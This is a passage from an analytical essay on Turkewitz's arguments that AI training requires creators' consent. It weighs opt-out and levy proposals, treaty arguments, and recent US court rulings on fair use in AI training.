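Turkewitz was therefore right that Japan had not removed copyright from AI development. But three of the four features he listed are not conditions of Article 30-4, which covers most training. The article lets companies train commercial models without a licence and gives copyright owners no general right to opt out. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that every country had limited its exceptions to encourage licensing.

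The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive supports him better. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial use, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner must normally reserve it in a form that software can read. Both articles apply only to works the user can lawfully access.

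Turkewitz called the directive imperfect but "thoughtful", mainly because it let owners prohibit uses at their discretion. Owners can do this under Article 4 but not under Article 3, which they cannot override even by contract. Article 4 also puts the burden on owners, because their works can be mined unless they opt out. Turkewitz later rejected such opt-outs.

### Whether computers only measure the past

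Turkewitz then objected to the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In his view, intelligence involves judgement and learning involves comprehension, and computers are capable of neither. They can find patterns that people miss and make predictions from them, but they are "measuring the past, not dreaming about the future". He thought the terms encouraged people to see AI as inevitable and to forget that societies can decide how to develop and use it.

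AI's recent results in mathematics count against the claim about the past. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. A system that could only summarise what people already knew or believed would have been unlikely to arrive at 2.25.

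The system relied on existing mathematics, as Turkewitz could point out, but human mathematicians do too. The proof shows that a computer trained on past work can discover something that was not in that work. It does not settle whether a computer can understand anything or feel inspired.

His case for consent does not depend on this argument about language, because the developer copies the works and would need permission whatever happens inside the model. The argument matters more as a reply to the analogy with human readers. People can learn from a book without asking the author, so if a model learns in the same sense, its developer may seem entitled to the same freedom.

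*Fair Learning*, an article in the Texas Law Review, makes the opposing case in terms of learning, asking whether copyright law will "allow robots to learn". It argues that developers should generally be free to train on copyrighted databases, partly because this would encourage people to build new databases and open them to public scrutiny. The more capable AI becomes, the harder it is for Turkewitz to answer that machines don't learn. A better answer is that developers copy enormous numbers of works, whereas a person can learn from a borrowed book without copying it.

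### The Clearview comparison

Clearview had collected photographs from Facebook and other sites to build a database for identifying people by their faces. Turkewitz observed that many people condemned this, including some who did not usually support copyright. He thought most people understood that putting a personal picture on a public website did not give a company permission to harvest it, and he argued that the same should hold for songs, books and other expressive works.

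The critics Turkewitz had in mind may have included Wu, his opponent over digital locks. *Fair Learning* quotes Wu's call for a class-action copyright lawsuit over a product licensed to law enforcement, most likely Clearview's.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that material on the open web is free to take, but it does not show that the two cases need the same rule. Much of the objection to Clearview was to what its database could do, such as let the police or a stranger identify someone in a crowd. A person could oppose that and still accept the use of the same photographs to train a program that recognises cats. Turkewitz acknowledged that the use of a database matters as well as how a company builds it, but he did not separate the two objections.

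Copyright also protects privacy poorly. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the person who took it, so a photographer could consent to Clearview's copying even if the person in the picture objected. A 2008 Illinois law addresses the problem more directly by requiring companies to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face.

### Consent, innovation and China

Turkewitz next accepted, for the sake of argument, that asking for consent would slow innovation. He asked whether people wanted "a society which champions lack of consent as a virtue", and answered that he did not. He replied similarly to the argument that the United States would lose to a China unconstrained by copyright, saying that technology should reflect a society's values even when a rival's does not. He added that he was not claiming China had abandoned consent.

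Three years earlier, he and Manne had criticised Wu for opposing a useful technology because of what might go wrong, but Turkewitz was now willing to delay one himself. The two positions are consistent if taking work without permission is already a harm, as he believed. The essay gives readers who do not share that belief little reason to accept the delay, and the loss from delay looks greater now that AI is solving major problems in mathematics.

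Turkewitz's appeal to consent also leaves a gap in his argument. Copyright has never required permission for every use, and nobody thinks a critic who quotes a novel has violated its author's personhood. Turkewitz needed to explain why training is more like pressing a pirate CD than like quoting, but he mostly assumed that it is. The copyright owner also isn't always the creator. A record label that owns a recording might license it for training against the musician's wishes, which would satisfy copyright law but not protect the "personhood and choice" that Turkewitz said he wanted to protect.

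Turkewitz did not discuss what would happen if developers moved their training to countries with looser rules. Copyright is territorial, so a company that could not get permission in the United States might make its copies in Japan under Article 30-4. His argument in the Equustek case, that global businesses must follow the rules wherever they operate, suggests one response. A country could require any company selling AI services there to show that it had permission for its training material, wherever the training took place, but he did not propose this in the essay.

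## Opposing opt-outs and levies for generative AI

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, generative AI, which produces text, pictures or music on request, became Turkewitz's main subject over the next few years. In an August 2023 post, Turkewitz (2023) praised Judy Estrin's essay *The Case Against AI Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as a "withering attack on Silicon Valley exceptionalism". In May 2024 he reviewed two law professors' plan for settling the copyright dispute, and in 2025 he criticised a related idea from two economists.

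Both plans came from people who agreed with Turkewitz that AI companies were exploiting creators and who wanted the companies to pay. He objected that the plans would still let the companies use creative work without asking first.

### The Pasquale and Sun proposal

Frank Pasquale of Cornell and Haochen Sun of the University of Hong Kong proposed the 2024 plan. They expected the lawsuits over AI training to drag on while creators went unpaid, so they asked legislators to combine an opt-out with a levy (Pasquale and Sun, 2024).

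The opt-out would work like the procedure for removing pirated material from websites:

1. A copyright owner finds that an AI system has produced a copy of a work, or something substantially similar. The owner sends the company a notice with evidence of the copying and of ownership.
2. The company either contests the notice and explains why, or stops its system from producing such material again. It could delete the work from its datasets, filter the system's output or try "machine unlearning", which aims to remove a work's influence from a trained model.
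3. A company that fails to respond promptly to a valid notice pays a penalty. If the two sides cannot agree, the owner can still sue.

Pasquale and Sun suggested an annual deadline for notices, so that a company would not have to retrain a model more than once a year. They thought this would help people who could not afford a lawsuit, which cost an average of $278,000 from pretrial through appeal.

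The opt-out would not let owners object to training until they had documented an infringing output, so a novelist whose book helped train a model would have no grounds for a notice if the model never reproduced it. Pasquale and Sun also described the opt-out as an exit for owners dissatisfied with the levy, but many of those owners would be unable to use it.

Owners who had neither opted out nor licensed their work would receive a share of the levy. Lawmakers could base the levy on a company's spending, its use of particular datasets or its revenue. At five per cent, one of the rates discussed, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay $500 million. Companies that had licensed all their training material would pay nothing, and small or non-profit developers might pay little.

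Critics of such levies expect each payment to be trivial. Pasquale and Sun responded using the example of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books used in AI training. A single levy of $5 million, divided equally, would pay at least $25 a book, and $50 million would pay at least $250. They left the rules for distributing the money to later work. They also argued that a levy would be worthwhile even if it barely raised most owners' incomes, because it would take some of the gains from companies that had used work without permission.

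One of their precedents was the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, passed while Turkewitz was at the RIAA. It imposed a charge of two per cent of the wholesale price on certain digital recorders, up to $8 per device, and the proceeds went to artists, publishers and related parties.

### The Mazzucato and Gernone proposal

In July 2025 the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone proposed a different levy in an essay for Project Syndicate, a commentary site. They would charge AI companies a share of their gross revenue and give the money to independent funds that support creators. A charge on profits would raise little from a company with large sales that spent everything it earned.

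Pasquale and Sun wanted to pay the owners of the works that companies had used. Mazzucato and Gernone treated culture as a public good that society needs to fund collectively, as it funds roads. Under their approach, money could therefore go to a young musician whose songs no AI company had used, while a songwriter whose work had trained several models might receive nothing. Mazzucato and Gernone opposed stricter copyright enforcement because they thought it would put more knowledge under private control.

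### Training as a "consumptive" use

Turkewitz set out his objection in his review of Pasquale and Sun's essay. Kaufman (2025) quotes the review at length in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*. Roy Kaufman is an executive at Copyright Clearance Center, the licensing company that reprinted Turkewitz's first AI essay, and he shares Turkewitz's view that training generally requires consent.

The review distinguishes secondary uses of a work, which leave its main market largely intact, from "consumptive" uses, which replace that market. Home taping is a plausible example of a secondary use, since record companies could keep selling albums while a levy made up for some of the lost sales. Turkewitz classed AI training as consumptive, presumably because a model can produce substitutes for the works it was trained on. A training licence might then be the last valuable sale an owner makes, one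 that "exhausts the entire value of the underlying work".

If he is right, the owner must be able to negotiate before training starts and refuse a bad offer. A levy takes away that bargaining power, because a company that can use a song by paying a fixed charge has little reason to offer the songwriter more, however much the songwriter stands to lose.

Turkewitz repeated the objection on LinkedIn in 2025, replying to Mazzucato and Gernone. He agreed with their motives but called opt-outs and levies "exactly the wrong response to the challenge of AI". He wanted policy to focus on making creators' exclusive rights work in practice.

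He was less certain about the economics than this suggests. In 2024 he wrote only that a licence "might" exhaust a work's value. In 2025 he called training "entirely consumptive" but also said it was unclear whether AI would wholly erase the value of the works. This uncertainty does not defeat his argument, because a creator cannot easily withdraw a work after a model has been trained on it, and can reasonably want a say beforehand when the possible loss is so large. But his reason for rejecting every levy depends on a forecast that may hold for only some kinds of work.

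### The treaty argument

Turkewitz also argued that international law rules out opt-outs and levies for AI training. The Berne Convention forbids formalities, which are conditions, such as registration, that authors must meet before they can enjoy or exercise their rights. He considered an opt-out a formality because authors would lose control of their work unless they took a specific step.

His case against levies relied on the second part of the three-step test, which bars exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation. Paying copyright owners can reduce the harm to their interests, which the third part covers, but an exception that fails the second part is still not allowed.

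The argument about levies is sound if training conflicts with normal exploitation, so it depends on the same forecast about the market. The argument about formalities is more doubtful, because the Berne Convention lets countries allow the press to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. That provision is narrow, but it shows that not every opt-out is a forbidden formality under the treaty.

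### Whether he changed his mind about opt-outs

Turkewitz now opposes opt-outs for generative AI, but in his 2020 essay he praised the EU's copyright directive, which lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining. The EU's later AI Act confirmed that developers must respect these opt-outs when they train generative AI models, except in scientific research, according to *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*.

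Turkewitz wanted owners to control the use of their work in both periods, but his view of opt-outs changed. In 2024 he objected to opt-outs in general, not just to the Pasquale and Sun version. If he had rejected only that version, he could consistently have accepted the EU's, which is much stronger because it lets owners object in advance and for any reason.

The spread of generative AI probably explains much of the change. Data mining had often meant analysing works for patterns or facts, but by 2024 models could produce songs and pictures that might compete with the originals. This gave him a new reason to consider training consumptive. The spread of generative AI does not explain his treaty argument, however. Berne's ban on formalities is much older than the directive, so if an opt-out was an unlawful formality in 2024, it was already one in 2020. He may have overlooked the problem or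 thought it tolerable in a law he already considered imperfect.

### Whether models replace the works they learn from

In a 2025 online exchange with Turkewitz, a supporter of the Mazzucato and Gernone levy challenged the idea of consumptive use, arguing that many models do not replace the works they learn from and that models store statistical patterns instead of complete works.

The point about storage has limited force. Pasquale and Sun cite a study in which the image generator Stable Diffusion copied from its training data about 1.88% of the time. A songwriter can also lose customers to a model that copies no songs but produces many new ones in a similar style.

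Turkewitz's description of a single sale that uses up a work's value fits stock photographs and background music better than it fits a newspaper or a famous singer's recordings. A programming assistant may have learned some of its English from novels, but people don't use it instead of reading them. Owners can also license their work for training and keep selling it. By 2024 OpenAI had made such deals with the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Le Monde, all of which continued to publish news.

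### Licensing at the scale of the internet

The same critic argued that individual consent is unworkable because models learn from trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Nobody can trace most of this material to its authors, and negotiating with each of them would cost too much. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) likewise told a federal court that licensing content at internet scale is impossible.

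Collective licensing solves part of the problem. For decades, ASCAP and BMI, two US collecting societies, have sold blanket licences covering large catalogues of songs, and songwriters choose whether to join. Turkewitz objects to schemes that include copyright owners without their agreement, such as extended collective licensing, in which a society also licenses the works of people who never joined. Kaufman, whose company sells licences, reports that AI developers want material that is not available online. He points out that developers gain no advantage over competitors by training on the same works.

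Voluntary licences would miss much of the web, including forum posts, product reviews and personal pages by people who will never join a collecting society. Under Turkewitz's rule, developers could not use this material unless an exception covered it. The critic suggested combining advance licensing for valuable works, levies for works whose authors cannot be identified, and unions or registries to help creators bargain.

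Turkewitz responded by quoting one of his essays on international law, in which he proposed letting creators decide "how, or whether" others use their works in building the digital world and called consent the right approach "both morally and legally". He restated his principle but did not explain how developers could find so many people and ask for their consent.

If consent is always a moral requirement, it should not matter whether a use is secondary or consumptive. Yet Turkewitz accepted in 2024 that levies and opt-outs might suit secondary uses. His case against applying them to AI therefore cannot rest on consent alone. He also needs the claim about lost market value, which the critic disputed.

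Sag also argues that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms. If AI fills the market with cheap songs, one songwriter's refusal to allow training on their work would hardly change the model and would not stop the songs from appearing. A right to refuse protects the market only if enough songwriters use it, or if developers cannot build good models without the work of those who do. A levy could at least pay the people who lost income.

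### Who would benefit from stronger copyright

The Canadian law professor Carys Craig calls relying on copyright to protect creators from AI a "copyright trap". She argues that it would serve a few powerful interests and harm the more vulnerable people who find it most attractive. Many musicians and writers have signed their rights over to a label or publisher, which could license their work for training and keep most of the fee.

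The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more concerned about the effect on technology. In *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, it warns that without fair use, "crushing copyright liability" could stunt AI development. That danger is probably greatest for small developers, since the largest companies can afford lawyers and licences.

Craig's objection also applies to Pasquale and Sun's alternative, which would distribute a levy to copyright owners. They left open whether authors, owners or both should be able to opt out. Mazzucato and Gernone's funds could avoid the problem by paying artists directly, although payment would not let artists refuse to have their work used for training.

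To protect an artist's own choice, Turkewitz would need to support more than current copyright law, such as a right to refuse AI training that the artist could not sign away to a label.

### The Bartz and Kadrey rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on AI training. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He compared the fear of competition from AI among the authors who had sued to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. He also held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to a market in training licences.

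This was an almost complete rejection of the argument about consumptive use. The piracy ruling, however, supports Turkewitz's insistence that developers acquire works lawfully. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, but the settlement did not give authors the choice he wants them to have before their works are copied.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use, but he took a different view of market harm. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* discusses his theory of "market dilution", under which AI can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works copy nothing. Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* quotes his view that this theory will often win the case for copyright owners. He said the authors suing Meta lost because they "made the wrong arguments" and offered too little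 evidence.

Market dilution is the closest either judge came to Turkewitz's claim that training can consume a work's value. But Chhabria would require evidence about the market for the works in question, while Turkewitz applies the claim to training in general. Chhabria also agreed with Alsup that lost training licence fees did not count as harm, which makes it harder to argue in a US court that such licences are part of a work's normal exploitation.

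### The Thomson Reuters appeal

Copyright owners did better in September 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

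The ruling supports Turkewitz's position where a company trains a product to replace the source of its training material. It supports his position less for general-purpose models, which have many uses besides competing with a particular book or song. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case", and Ross's product searched for legal material instead of generating new works.

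Madigan (2026) nevertheless argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is a warning for generative AI companies. The article was written for the Copyright Alliance, a coalition that Turkewitz's Artist Rights Alliance joined in 2022. Authors Alliance, another writers' group, criticises the court's treatment of fair use and merger in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Creators' organisations are therefore divided over how far copyright should restrict training.

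### The OpenAI case and the Justice Department

A larger test is under way in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined lawsuits that authors, The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

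The US government supports the developers. In a statement that Sag dates to September 1, 2026, the Justice Department said that training is fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI has cited the statement along with other supporting briefs. The statement does not bind Stein, but it is a serious setback for Turkewitz's treaty argument. At the RIAA, he relied on the US government to press other countries to protect copyright, but a government that defends unlicensed training at home is unlikely to start a trade case against another country for allowing it.

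The Copyright Alliance (2026) took the opposite side in an October brief, arguing that training does not serve a transformative purpose, meaning one sufficiently different from the original work's, and that a market for training licences already exists. It relied heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which found that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph he based it on. The coalition also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against fair use.

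These arguments support Turkewitz's demand for permission and don't depend on his stronger claim that training might use up a work's entire value. Sag replies that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that a few licensing deals do not prove that a broader market exists. But he accepts that lawful access to training material may matter in some cases.

If Stein rules for the publishers, he could still award damages without ordering OpenAI to stop using their work. If OpenAI wins and the decision survives appeal, Turkewitz would probably need Congress to change the law. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes one such change, a new exclusive right to license AI training, which would let owners refuse permission as well as charge for it.
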